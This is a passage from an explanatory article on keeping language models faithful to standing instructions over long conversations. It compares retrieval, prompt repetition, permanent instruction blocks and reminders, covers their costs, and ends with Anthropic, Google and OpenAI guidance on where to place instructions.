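
The lowest score came when retrieval by topic discarded the rule. "Begin every reply with the letter O" has nothing in common with a question about sports, so the system leaves it out of the prompt. The model did much better with the whole conversation in its prompt, so it must have been using the rule at least some of the time.

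Removing the model's own replies raised the score from 6.63 to 7.89, even though the instruction stayed at the front. This may have helped because it shortened the distance between the instruction and the new reply, or because it left the model with no earlier mistakes to copy. Researchers could separate these effects by replacing the removed replies with neutral text of the same length.

### Tokens, echoes and rigidity

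Repeating a short rule adds little text. At one copy every 2,000 tokens, the euro rule makes a session 2.5 percent longer. Repeating a whole prompt doubles the input and roughly quadruples the number of token pairs that full attention processes. A prompt that fills more than half of the context window can't be repeated in full. Leviathan and colleagues found no increase in response time on most requests, because a model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but the Claude models slowed down on very long requests.

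Hong, Zhang and colleagues' system saves time in long conversations because it shortens the prompt. In conversations of more than 60 turns, it reduced the average response time from 27.3 to 9.4 seconds, but in two-turn conversations it added about 1.3 seconds.

A model may also echo a reminder and discuss the rule instead of just following it. Xiang observed this after strengthening a model's attention to an instruction to write in French. Leins and colleagues hid their reminders from the other speaker and deleted them after one reply, but they didn't measure whether the conversations still sounded natural.

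Rigidity may be the more serious cost. Hong, Zhang and colleagues define the permanent block by the update

$$M^{(t+1)}=M^{(t)}\cup I(u_{t+1}),$$

where *M* is the set of stored instructions and *I* picks out any new one in the user's message *u*. The formula can add an instruction but never remove one. If the user starts with euros and later switches to dollars, both rules remain at the front of every prompt, and the model has to work out which is current.

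On a test set of 418 messages, the classifier missed about one in ten standing instructions, and more than a third of the messages it selected weren't standing instructions. A wrong selection could turn a request to summarize one article in 200 words into a limit on every later reply.

The monitor in Leins and colleagues' experiment steered the student back toward the behavior in the first four messages, whether or not that had been a good portrayal. A reminder based on a model's own early replies can therefore preserve a mistake.

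### What developers recommend

The large developers have given somewhat different advice about where to put instructions and questions. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic advised Claude users to put long documents at the top of a prompt and the question at the end, and reported that this improved the quality of answers by up to 30 percent in its tests. In its guidance for Gemini 3, Google also recommended putting the question after a large body of material, but putting constraints on behavior and format at the beginning or in the system prompt. In its guide to GPT-4.1, OpenAI recommended putting instructions both before and after long material, or before it if they appear only once.

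The experiments give each recommendation some support. Putting the request at both ends helped with lists of identifiers but not with ordinary passages. Tian and colleagues' results support OpenAI's recommended position for a single copy, at least for searching a table. One of the two models they tested was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Liu, Zeng and colleagues' results support putting the request at the end, but only for small models trained on that format. The best position may well differ for other models or tasks.

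Google's distinction between constraints and questions makes sense for standing rules, because a question usually matters only for the next answer. But these recommendations concern the layout of a single prompt. In a session of 100,000 tokens, a rule at the beginning gets farther away with every step, and the experiments with reminders suggest that software would have to keep repeating it.
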